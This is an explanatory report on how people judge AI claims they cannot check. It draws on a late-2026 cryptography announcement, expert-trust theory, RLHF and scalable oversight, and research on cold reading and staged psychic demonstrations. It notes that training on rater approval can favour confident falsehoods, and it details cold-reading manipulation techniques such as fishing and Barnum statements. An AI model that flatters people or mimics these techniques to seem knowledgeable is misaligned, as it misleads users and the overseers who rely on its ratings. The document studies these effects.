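# How people judge AI claims to superior knowledge that they cannot check

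## When is an AI's claim to know more than we do impossible to check?

A claim of superior knowledge is a statement by a person or system said to know more about the subject than the listener. Examples include a doctor's diagnosis and a psychic's account of a stranger's past. AI systems now make many such claims, some of them about things no human has worked out. The judge is the person or weaker AI model that must decide whether to accept a claim, and can err by accepting a false one (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false rejection). Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how judges make that decision, mostly without AI in mind.

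On 5 December 2026, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced a finding that the general public could not check. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Although the claim came from companies rather than an AI, outsiders were in much the same position as a user who cannot check what an AI claims to know.

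Outsiders had to rely mostly on the word of officials. US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms, and he had learned of the discovery from the centre's American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Outsiders could not tell whether the flaws only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke a standard completely. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes the online speculation that followed, including fears that banks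 were days from being exposed. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

### What a judge can check, and with what

People can check some claims directly, by looking or by redoing the work. If an AI system reports that a contract has no termination clause, anyone with a few hours can read the contract to check.

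Other claims are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take months of computing, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses a similarly checkable attack that an Anthropic model found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack came as code that runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK set up as a challenge, so anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys.

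Anthropic published a second result alongside it that is far harder to check. It speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher used almost everywhere. The attacker must first obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages and then perform about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, so nobody will ever run the attack. It exists only as an analysis on paper, and Green doubted whether the speedup would hold up if someone worked out every detail. A formal proof that a computer can check would help, but experts would still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim people care about.

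Some claims can be checked only later. In March 2026 Google warned that quantum computers might crack common encryption by the end of the decade. By 2030 everyone will know whether they can, but that won't help a bank deciding today whether to replace its systems.

People who can neither inspect a claim nor wait to see whether it proves true can still look for signs of reliability, such as the claimant's record, credentials and motives, and whether others agree. Some claims cannot be checked at all, because nothing the person judging them will ever observe depends on whether they are true. For example, an AI adviser might tell someone that a job they turned down would have made them miserable. No later event will show how they would have felt in that job.

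Whether a claim can be checked depends on who is judging it and what tools they have, so a claim can move from one of these categories to another. In the same week as the secret discoveries, Anthropic also published theoretical results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, it had shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of academic cryptographers. The group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack matters in theory but would currently require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. A layperson could not have worked that out, just as they could not have read the classified file, but they could rely on named experts who had seen the mathematics and published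 their assessment. Those experts had used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, so their check also relied partly on the kind of tool that had produced the claim.

A claim can sometimes be checked even when its basis is secret. Google did not disclose the method behind its March warning but published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that shows that someone has something without revealing it. The proof concerned a design for a quantum circuit that, by Google's account, needed only 1,175 logical qubits (the basic units of quantum information) for a key step in breaking elliptic curve cryptography. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, notes that experts had put the requirement at least twenty times higher. Google's program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, counted the resources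 it used, and produced a certificate that anyone could verify.

Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits had forged a proof of a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts how bugs in Google's code let the firm certify a circuit with 1,164 qubits and none of the resource-intensive operations known as Toffoli gates, which is impossible for a circuit doing that job. Google's original verification software accepted the forgery. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood, but people who had trusted the proof had also relied on the program behind it, which few of them could have audited. A zero-knowledge proof would not have fully suited the December announcement either, because it hides the method but states the result, and the companies were also withholding the names of the weak algorithms.

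### Credence goods and the novice's problem

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot assess even afterwards. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix is diseased. The patient feels the same after recovery either way, so a surgeon who removes healthy appendixes may still have many grateful patients, whereas a bad restaurant loses customers once they have tasted the food. Much of what people ask of AI systems is similarly hard to judge, even afterwards. Someone who receives a fluent but wrong explanation of a tax rule may be satisfied and never learn of the mistake, so their good opinion of the system is no evidence that it was right.

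The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the same difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, given that the novice lacks the knowledge to weigh their reasons, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- the agreement of further experts
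- appraisals of the experts by people competent to appraise them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

No single way of judging an expert is safe by itself. A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice which expert answers objections more readily, but a practised debater can do that while being wrong. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that people reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's word. Track records look more promising, because a novice can sometimes check a claim later that they could not check when it was made. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can go outside at the predicted minute and see whether it happens.

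By these standards, outsiders could reasonably conclude from the December announcement that the discovery was real, but they could learn almost nothing about how serious it was. The public had no arguments to examine. Two rival companies reported finding weaknesses separately, but outsiders had only their word that the work was separate and no dates to compare. The British agency that confirmed the news was competent to judge it, but it had heard the news from the Americans, and the public could not tell how much checking it had done itself. The companies' interests gave outsiders reasons both to doubt and to believe them. AI companies gain from a reputation for powerful models, and these two were also resisting calls to restrict their cryptographic research, as CyberScoop noted. But they had also committed to the real expense of moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first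 half of 2027 instead of several years later. Anthropic also had a record, since outsiders could test the HAWK attack.

Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that on 29 November the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan had urged people not to believe unverified claims that AI could suddenly break cryptographic systems. He called some of the rumours exaggerated and others plainly wrong. This was sensible advice about the rumours, but anyone who took it to mean that the laboratories had found nothing was wrong three days later.

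### Trust and discrimination

People judging an AI's claims need discrimination, the ability to accept true claims more often than false ones. Whether they trust AI too much or too little is a question about their average level of trust, which can be about right even if they accept false claims almost as often as true ones.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 false, and four judges go through them.

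| The judge accepts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 95% of true and 90% of false claims | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| 95% of true and 60% of false claims | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
| half of everything, at random | 450 | 50 | 10% |

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. A judge who accepts 95 percent of the true claims and 90 percent of the false ones looks careful because they reject 55 claims, but 45 of those are true. About 9.5 percent of the accepted claims are false, barely less than the 10 percent among all the claims. A judge who accepts just as many true claims but only 60 percent of the false ones lowers that share to about 6.6 percent. A judge who accepts half of the true claims and half of the false ones rejects far more than the other judges, including 450 true claims,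 but 10 percent of the claims they accept are still false.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an accepted claim is true equal the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for true claims to the rate for false ones. The original odds here are 9 to 1, so a ratio of 95 to 90 raises them only to 9.5 to 1, whereas 95 to 60 raises them to 14.25 to 1. If a judge becomes more sceptical and both rates fall in the same proportion, the ratio and the resulting odds stay the same.

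Whether such screening is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The weaker of the two discriminating judges rejects 45 true claims to stop 10 false ones, which makes sense only if accepting a false claim does more than 4.5 times the harm of rejecting a true one. The better judge stops 40 false claims while also rejecting 45 true ones, so the threshold is about 1.1. It may not be worth using either judge for a film recommendation, but even the weaker one might be worth using for a drug dose.

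### Human judgement in the training of AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI models, human raters compare a model's outputs and mark which they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its outputs score well, which makes the raters' verdicts the training target. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists reasons why these verdicts may be systematically wrong, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It deals with cases where an output is in principle good or bad, but the model knows more than the raters and any other AI systems that may be helping them. One example is computer code, when raters cannot tell just from reading it whether it will run.

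Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, but consistent ones remain, and training can amplify them. If a confident tone made the weaker judge from the table ten percentage points more likely to accept any claim (an invented figure), that judge would accept a plainly worded truth 95 percent of the time and a confident falsehood 100 percent of the time. Training on these ratings would favour the confident falsehood, even without any intent to deceive on the model's part. The better judge would accept the confident falsehood only 70 percent of the time, so training on that judge's ratings would still favour the truth.

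Developers also use human judgement as a safeguard once training is over. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, trace its role through every stage, from choosing training data to auditing systems and monitoring them while they carry out tasks. They identify five bottlenecks in this supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and expertise-limited verification. In the last of these, the supervisor, like a novice, does not know enough to tell whether the work is right. More raters or more time would ease a shortage of attention but do much less for a shortage of expertise, because people who cannot read code are poorly placed to find a bug in it, however many of them there are.

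Researchers try to get round this problem through scalable oversight, which means methods that let a judge supervise an AI system on tasks the judge could not do or assess unaided. UK AISI describes the usual strategy as reducing a hard question to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For instance, a rater might have an AI assistant or listen to two strong models argue against each other. These methods aim to make it easy to check claims that people would otherwise have to accept based on signs of reliability.

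### How far the comparison with psychics goes

Psychics and their clients offer the longest record of people judging claims to hidden knowledge, and parts of it apply to AI. Clients cannot inspect the source of a psychic's statements, so they judge them by how well they seem to fit and how confidently the psychic makes them. Cold reading, a set of techniques for seeming to know a stranger, exploits this. A user who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject may have little more to go on. In both cases, the person's satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, but it still rewards whatever produced it, through repeat business for the psychic and ratings for the model.

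The comparison with psychics breaks down because strong AI systems often do have hidden knowledge. In November 2026, one of them supplied most of a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Psychics have no such knowledge, so a client who rejects all their claims loses nothing of value, but rejecting all of the 1,000 claims above would mean rejecting 900 true ones. Studies of psychics can therefore show how people come to accept false claims, but not much about what people lose by rejecting true ones.

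An AI system can also be right and wrong in the same conversation, in the same tone. Green, writing on Cryptography Engineering, compared working with current models to wading in a pond whose floor drops away sharply, because they are helpful up to a certain point and useless beyond it. In Green's experience, someone doing advanced research can still find that point easily, though it keeps moving outwards. A novice lacks this sense of where a model stops being helpful.

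## How does cold reading work?

Ray Hyman's *Cold Reading* (1977) is the classic account of how psychics and fortune-tellers seem to know things about strangers. Hyman, a psychologist, read palms for money as a teenager and later taught students to give readings so they could see how well the method works.

In Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, Chris Roe, a psychologist at the University of Northampton, arranges the techniques in a hierarchy. The lowest level consists of prepared statements that a reader could send by post. At higher levels, the reader learns from the client's reactions and answers, and the reading becomes more specific. Readers skip levels when they can. If a client starts talking about her divorce as soon as she arrives, the reader doesn't need to begin with general remarks about her character.

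The Society for Psychical Research, a British organisation that studies claims of psychic ability, publishes the Psi Encyclopedia. Roe argues there that sceptics use the term "cold reading" loosely and overestimate what the basic techniques can achieve. According to the encyclopedia's biographical entry, *Chris A Roe*, he has also co-authored meta-analyses that reported significant effects in studies of dream telepathy and healing without contact. Hyman is a committed sceptic, so it is reassuring that he and Roe agree on most of what readers do.

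### The technique, step by step

Before saying anything about the client, the reader makes the client share responsibility for the reading's success. Hyman advises readers to act confidently but claim little, and to tell clients that the result depends as much on their cooperation as on the reader. Readers should also say that messages may come through imperfectly, so clients need to translate them into the terms of their own lives. Hyman considers this the most important advice. It gives the reader an excuse if the reading fails, and it prompts clients to search their memories for anything that fits.

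Clients who try to make sense of a reading can find meaning where there is none. Hyman describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people ask a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. The answers came from a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant was sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

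The reader can now start on stock statements. Many are Barnum statements, which fit almost everyone but seem personal to the people who hear them, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." In a useful variety, the reader credits the client with both a trait and its opposite, such as being shy but also the life of the party in the right mood. The magician Ian Rowland, in *Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, calls this a "rainbow ruse". Roe also describes statements that sound specific but apply to many people, such as that the client once wore their hair much longer or shorter. Readers also mention trivial details, such as a box of unsorted photographs, which clients are likely to notice only if the details are right.

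To make more specific guesses, the reader sorts clients by the type of person they seem to be and the problem they are likely to have. Age alone suggests a lot. Roe quotes one writer who says that people's main concerns are sex and relationships until about 25, then jobs, money and the home until the mid-thirties, and after that their children's futures and their parents' health. Clothes and jewellery give more clues. Hyman retells a story from the 1930s about a woman of about thirty who visited a reader wearing a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and the kind of shoes advertised for foot trouble. The reader guessed that she was a widow, that her husband had left her penniless, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. Most of his female customers came about love or money, so he also guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about marrying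 so soon. He was right, according to the magician who told the story, but stories about wrong guesses are less likely to be retold.

A reader who can see the client can raise a topic in general terms and adjust to her reaction, so the first guess doesn't have to be right. If she leans forward or nods slightly, the reader says more about the topic, and if she frowns or looks away, the reader tries something else. People react differently, so some readers begin with harmless questions, such as whether the client has had a reading before, to learn what her "yes" and "no" look like. Roe compares the process to following a tree from trunk to branch to twig. Five clear reactions, each deciding between two alternatives, are enough to pick out one possibility from 32.

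Clients often give a cold reader the information themselves. Fishing means getting them to do so without noticing, typically by making a question sound like a statement. If a reader says "I'm getting something about a car crash?" and the client replies that it was her brother, the reader treats her answer as confirmation. Fishing can also reveal facts about other subjects. A client who is told that someone close to her has been ill may mention a husband or daughter the reader didn't know she had.

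The reader saves these facts, changes the subject, and later returns to them in different words. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for three-quarters of the time. Afterwards, the client insisted she had not said a word and praised the reader for telling her what she had said herself. Hyman saw something similar in Doctor, an early computer program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed.

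Hot reading uses information gathered beforehand. An assistant might search a coat that the client left outside, or the reader might look the client up on social media. Roe puts hot reading at the top of the hierarchy because readers mix such facts in with everything else, although it is not strictly cold reading. It can supply details that would be almost impossible to guess, so a client who hears an unusual name and an exact date may correctly rule out luck but still be mistaken about where the reader got them.

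### An invented example

A woman of about sixty visits a reader for the first time. She is wearing a man's watch that is too big for her.

| The reader says | The client's response | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "I only get pieces. You'll have to help me fit them together." | She nods. | There is no information yet, but she has agreed to do the interpreting. |
| "You can be good company, but you keep a lot to yourself." | She says that this is exactly what she is like. | This is a stock statement, a rainbow ruse. |
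| "There's been a change, maybe with money, maybe at home." | She looks down at the word "home". | Both are common worries at her age. Her reaction picks one out. |
| "I have a man here. Is it something with his chest?" | She says that it was her husband's heart, and that he died in March. | The watch suggested a man, and heart disease is a common cause of death. She supplies the rest. |
| "There are some photographs that you haven't sorted." | She says that they are in the spare room. | Many homes have some. She supplies the room. |
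| Twenty minutes later: "He was with you until the spring. He knows that you don't like going into that spare room." | She starts to cry. | The reader is repeating what she said about March and the room, plus one new guess about how she feels. |

The client may later tell a friend that the reader knew when her husband had died and that she avoided the spare room. A friend who hears only this version cannot tell that the client supplied both details herself.

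### Forer's classroom experiment

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how convincing stock statements can be without any steering or fishing. In his experiment, described in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949), 39 psychology students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book.

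The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a perfect 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for a mean of 4.26. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had a similar one in their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

Many of the statements were true of the students. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, though only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. But the students concluded too much from this. Only two accepted all 13 statements, yet 16 rated the sketch as perfect, and 38 of the 39 rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality. The questionnaire ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and rated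 the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4.

Forer used the term "personal validation" for judging a method by asking people whether its description of them is right. This cannot work when the description is made up of statements that are true of almost everyone, because people would agree with them just as often if the method measured nothing.

Psychology students still fall for this. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 students took a fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. About 85 percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 percent were willing to use it in their future careers.

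### Tailoring, flattery and status

People accept a general description more readily if they think someone made it for them. Hyman (2012), in *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, reports an experiment in which the psychologist C. R. Snyder gave everyone the same horoscope to rate from 1 to 5. People who heard that it was generally true of everyone gave it an average of 3.24. The average was 3.76 among those who believed it drew on their year and month of birth, and 4.38 when they believed it drew on the exact day as well. (Hyman's 1977 article gives the last figure as 4.98, apparently a misprint.)

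Flattery also helps, according to Dickson and Kelly's 1985 review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. Its effect is hard to measure because making a sketch more flattering may also change how many people it is true of. In experiments at Harvard in the 1950s, Hyman and his students got the best results with about 75 percent desirable traits that seemed specific and 25 percent undesirable traits that seemed common. The faults apparently made the praise more believable.

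The cold reader's status seems to have a limited effect on whether people accept a reading. Hyman held that people will accept even inaccurate readings from someone with prestige, but Dickson and Kelly concluded that status makes a difference only when the content is unflattering. They describe an experiment in which students who admitted they were inexperienced gave their friends a stock profile. The friends rated it 4.05 on average, not far below the 4.38 that a psychologist had received for such profiles in an earlier experiment. People rated computer-printed profiles no higher than handwritten ones.

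Confidence in the method may matter more. In another experiment, Hyman told half the students that a stock sketch came from astrology and the other half that it came from a new test called the Harvard Basic Personality Profile. The two groups found the individual statements equally true, but the second group rated the sketch as a whole significantly higher. Students in the astrology group said the statements would fit anyone. They noticed this because they already distrusted astrology, while the other group had no reason to be suspicious.

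The right question can also help people notice that a profile is generic. Dickson and Kelly cite work in which students rated a stock profile as accurate but, when asked directly, recognised that it would describe their classmates equally well. When feedback is specific, people also often have no trouble telling true from false. The acceptance of Barnum statements therefore shows that "Is this true of me?" is a poor test of whether a reader knows anything, not that people know nothing about themselves.

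Even seeing a genuine description alongside a fake one may not help people much. Hyman cites a study in which 44 students each received two sketches, a fake and a genuine one that two experienced psychologists had written from the student's own results on a standard personality test. Twenty-six students said that the fake described them better. Hyman concluded that universal statements can be more persuasive than genuine descriptions. But if all 44 had tossed coins, 26 or more would have picked the fake about one time in seven, so the result fits equally well with students who could not tell the difference.

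### How many hits come from luck

Suppose a cold reader makes ten independent statements, each true of 30 percent of people. The chance that exactly *k* of them are true of a client is the number of ways to choose *k* statements from ten, multiplied by 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ. The chance is about 3 percent for no true statements, 12 percent for one and 23 percent for two. About 97 percent of clients will therefore hear at least one true statement, and about 62 percent will hear three or more.

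For *A Newspaper Survey* (1997), the psychologist Susan Blackmore asked readers of the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which of ten statements typical of psychics were true of them, and 6,238 replied. Nearly 30 percent owned a recording of Handel's *Water Music*, 34 percent had a scar on their left knee, and 21 percent had someone called Jack in the family. On average, 2.42 of the ten statements were true of each person. At these rates, if the statements were independent, at least one would be true of about 94 percent of people, and three or more would be true of about 45 percent. The rates would differ in other groups, since the respondents were self-selected *Telegraph* readers and about three-quarters of them were 45 or older.

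A reader is even more likely to make a lucky guess in front of an audience. A detail that is true of one person in a hundred has an 87 percent chance of fitting somebody in a random audience of 200. Roe mentions a report that the medium Rebecca Rosen gave 72 different first names in a single show.

### Do clients misjudge the odds or forget the misses?

Blackmore asked respondents how many of the ten statements would be true of the first person they met in the street. They guessed 3.57 on average, though only 2.42 were true of themselves. Believers in extrasensory perception overestimated by about as much as nonbelievers. This is evidence against the claim, common among writers on cold reading, that clients underestimate how many other people share their circumstances. If respondents had thought their own circumstances were unusual, they should have guessed a number below their own.

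The one difference the survey found was that believers said more of the statements were true of them, 2.56 on average against 2.23 for non-believers. Blackmore suggested that believers might interpret statements more broadly, such as by counting distant relatives as family. But the gap was largest for having a scar on the left knee, and there was no gap for having someone called Jack in the family, even though the statement about the scar leaves less room for interpretation.

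Blackmore's result counts against the idea that believers are just bad at probability, but it does not rule out every version of that idea. Someone can overestimate how many of the survey's statements are true of a stranger and still think their own scar is unusual, and nobody in the survey had just heard a psychic mention their scar. People may also judge personality descriptions differently from facts about scars and CDs. Dickson and Kelly cite several studies in which people rated a generic personality sketch as truer of themselves than of most people.

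A second explanation is that clients remember the hits and forget the misses. *An overview of cold reading strategies* (Roe and Roxburgh, 2013) lists this among the assumptions behind the technique that need testing. In his encyclopedia article, Roe reports little evidence that clients recall statements they rated accurate better than those they rated inaccurate. He bases this on his own study of a tarot reading and calls for much more research, so the question remains fairly open.

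Memory can also distort a reading in other ways. Three weeks after his experiment, Forer asked the students to write down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Of the 16 who had given it 5, the highest rating, eight remembered a lower one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem, since by then they knew he had fooled them. These students could only err downwards, but none of the students who had given lower ratings remembered a higher one. Clients who never learn of the trick don't have this reason to play down how impressed they were.

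Clients may reinterpret misses as hits while they listen, and so have no need to forget them. Hyman once gave readings on a radio phone-in, where he could not see the callers. He told a woman named Julie that a new opportunity was opening up for her. She replied that the opportunity was her husband's, but still called the reading "remarkably accurate". Roe is right that stock statements cannot produce a stranger's name or cause of death, but Julie was satisfied without such details.

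### How clients convince the reader

Satisfied clients can also persuade cold readers that they have a gift, which Hyman calls a "vicious circle". A reader may start with little faith in palmistry but grow more confident as client after client says the readings are right, and confidence is the first thing Hyman recommends for impressing clients. Each side takes the other's belief as evidence, although neither has checked independently. Hyman himself became a firm believer in palmistry, until he found that clients were just as happy when he told them the opposite of what their palms indicated.

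Performers call a reader who sincerely believes in their own powers a "shut-eye". A client cannot expose a shut-eye by looking for signs of lying, because the reader is not lying. A reader can become skilled at cold reading without understanding the technique or intending to deceive anyone, by keeping the phrases that please clients and dropping those that do not.

Trained professionals can get caught in the same feedback loop. Forer aimed his warning mainly at clinical psychologists, who sometimes checked a diagnosis by asking the patient whether it was correct. Dickson and Kelly point out that clients may praise clinicians more for vague, general statements than for accurate, specific ones. A psychologist who learns from that praise could become less accurate while feeling more competent.

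A client may keep trusting a fortune-teller even after a prediction fails. Hyman retells Freud's story of a fortune-teller who told a patient she would have twins. The patient never had children, but years later she still spoke highly of the fortune-teller. Freud concluded that the fortune-teller had sensed what the patient wanted and told her she would get it.

People may still believe in a cold reader's powers after he explains his method. For a television programme, Hyman gave readings to two women, who both called them 100 percent accurate. He then explained that he had picked up clues and made educated guesses. According to Hyman's manual, the women agreed this made sense but insisted he had been too accurate for it to be the whole explanation.

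## Why do staged demonstrations convince people of powers that do not exist?

The audience at a demonstration has to work out what caused an apparent success, such as a performer naming a colour that a volunteer chose in secret, whereas a cold reader's client has to decide whether statements about her are true. Often the performer does name the right colour, and the audience is wrong only about the cause. Mentalists, who use ordinary trickery to imitate mind reading or prediction, encourage this mistake by choosing the task and the props, controlling what the audience sees, and offering an explanation before anyone has thought of another.

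Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencing misinformation*, describe a typical routine. Five volunteers each take a die with a different colour on every side and secretly turn their chosen colour to the top. The performer correctly names four of the five colours. Someone guessing at random would get at least four right only about once in 300 attempts, so the audience can reasonably rule out luck. But the dice are trick devices that signal the top colour to the performer, and he gets one wrong on purpose to seem more genuine. He then claims to contact the dead father of a woman in the audience, who is secretly working with him. He gives the father's name as Zack when it was Jack, and she acts increasingly emotional as he adds details.

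### Does it help to say that the performer is a magician?

Researchers can test how much the explanation matters by showing everyone the same performance but describing the performer differently. In a classroom in 1980, Benassi, Singer and Reynolds introduced a magician to some students as a psychic and to others as a conjuror. *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) reports that students who were told the performer was a psychic gave more psychic explanations, but that more than half of each group considered them. *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn, 2015) describes a later experiment in which the label also changed students' explanations. But that performer did only one trick, in which a candle suddenly lit up, and few students thought it was paranormal.

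Lesaffre and her colleagues tried stronger material on three classes at Goldsmiths, University of London, with 49, 89 and 123 students in the final samples. Booklets told about half the students that the performer was a professional psychic and the rest that he was a professional magician whose act involved no real psychic skills. The label made no significant difference in any of the three studies. Of the 261 students, 96 agreed both that he had used psychic powers and that he had used ordinary trickery. The type of act mattered more than the label. Ratings of the psychic explanation were about one point higher on a seven-point scale when the performer pretended to contact the dead instead of doing card tricks.

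The students had good reason to be confused, because before they opened their booklets, the experimenter told all of them that the university's own research unit had tested the performer and that he had passed eight out of ten preliminary tests. Half of them then read that he was a magician. The study shows how people respond when researchers vouch for a performer and then say he is a magician. A disclaimer has more to overcome in that situation than when a theatre programme calls the act magic. Other Goldsmiths studies, including the one by Kuhn and colleagues, used almost the same introduction.

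Without competing labels, belief was common, but the headline figure overstates how firm it was. Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues recruited 419 psychology students in Switzerland for *Talking to the dead in the classroom* (2020) and classed about 65 percent of those they analysed as giving a psychic explanation. That figure includes some students who chose the midpoint of the scale for psychic powers and rejected trickery. Of the 388 who rated the psychic explanation, 215 (55 percent) agreed with it. When the students described the event in their own words, only 120 of 385 clearly described a psychic event, while 60 described a trick and 167 expressed doubts.

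The trick die failed, so the performer abandoned the colour guessing, and the only evidence of his powers that these students saw was a conversation with a woman who was working with him. Many still rushed forward afterwards to ask about his skills and whether he would use them on their behalf. Their average belief in spiritualism rose from 3.31 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, although their paranormal beliefs overall did not change.

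A demonstration can also spread false beliefs that sound scientific. In *Fake science* (Lan, Mohr and colleagues, 2018), a performer found a coin hidden in a lecturer's left or right hand four times out of four, in front of 90 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He claimed to use suggestion, tiny facial expressions and muscle movements, but he located the coin with a conjuring device. Students became more convinced that he had used such skills and that people could use them in other situations. The psychological explanation was the most popular, and few students considered a psychic one.

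Telling the Tsinghua students that the performer belonged to a magic association rather than a psychology association made no difference. The disclaimer was weak because the two versions of the instructions differed only in the association's name. People can also believe that a magician is using real psychological skill, so calling the performer a magician doesn't contradict the false explanation the way it contradicts a claim to talk to the dead.

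### Does it help to explain the trick?

Explaining the method reduces belief in psychic powers more than saying that the performer is a magician. In their first experiment, Kuhn and colleagues showed 225 prospective students the demonstrations with the dice and the dead father. One group received no warning, a second read that the performer was a magician with no psychic ability, and a third read that he was a magician who would use confederates, cold reading and electronic dice.

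The explanation lowered agreement with the psychic account by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no warning. Calling him a magician lowered it by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. This shorter warning may still have had an effect, but probably a smaller one. Both warnings raised agreement that he had used trickery by about a point, so students who read the shorter one accepted that there was a trick without fully giving up the psychic account.

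Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this happens because the word "magician" offers a general explanation but leaves the audience unable to say how he knew the father's name. Each detail they cannot explain may then seem like evidence of psychic powers. General belief in psychic phenomena rose significantly among students who had received no warning. It rose about half as much, a result of borderline significance, among those who knew only that he was a magician, and did not rise significantly among those who knew the method.

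In a second experiment, with 125 students, the researchers explained the tricks after the show. Belief in psychic phenomena fell and was still lower a week later among the 78 who answered again. But the researchers had not measured belief before the show, so the explanation may only have undone the show's effect. These students also knew in advance that the study was about magic and deception.

Only someone who knows the method and is willing to reveal it can explain a trick. Audiences usually have to look for the method themselves, using what they remember seeing.

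### What witnesses leave out

Witnesses often omit or misremember the details that would expose a trick. In 1887 Richard Hodgson and S. J. Davey reported on fake séances they had held for unsuspecting sitters, who then wrote down what had happened. Many sitters left out important events, put others in the wrong order, and believed they had seen genuine paranormal phenomena. *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room* (Wiseman, Greening and Smith, 2003) describes this and several later studies. In one from 1932, sitters failed to report that the experimenter had left the room. In another, from 1995, a pair of maracas moved by trickery, and one participant in five wrongly stated that people had examined them beforehand. Anyone who believed that testimony would wrongly rule out tampering.

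Wiseman and his co-authors tested whether a medium can change what witnesses report just by talking. At a 1996 convention for people interested in strange phenomena, an actor led eight séances in the dark with objects coated in luminous paint. A hidden assistant used a long stick to move a maraca and lift a ball. The actor then said that a small table was rising, although an infrared film showed that it stayed still. Two weeks later, 31 percent of the 110 people who returned a questionnaire said that the table had moved, and another 31 percent were unsure. The actor made no such claim about a handbell that also stayed still, and only 10 percent said that it had moved.

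A second experiment, in 1999, gave the result little support. This time the medium said that a stationary handbell was moving, and 11 percent agreed, while 10 percent said that a tambourine moved even though he had not mentioned it. Denying a real movement seemed far more effective. When he said that a moving slate was still, 86 percent reported that it had not moved, but only 9 percent said this of a candlestick that moved just as far. The researchers acknowledged that the candlestick may have been easier to see.

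They also concluded that believers in the paranormal were more open to suggestion than disbelievers, but their figures for the table give only modest support. Thirty-six percent of believers and 33 percent of disbelievers said that it had moved. The difference was larger among people who were confident that it had stayed still, who made up 31 percent of believers and 51 percent of disbelievers. Prior belief had a much greater effect on how people explained the events. In the first experiment, 40 percent of believers thought that some of the phenomena were genuinely paranormal, compared with 3 percent of disbelievers, even though the actor had said that he had no such powers.

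### A machine that seemed to read minds

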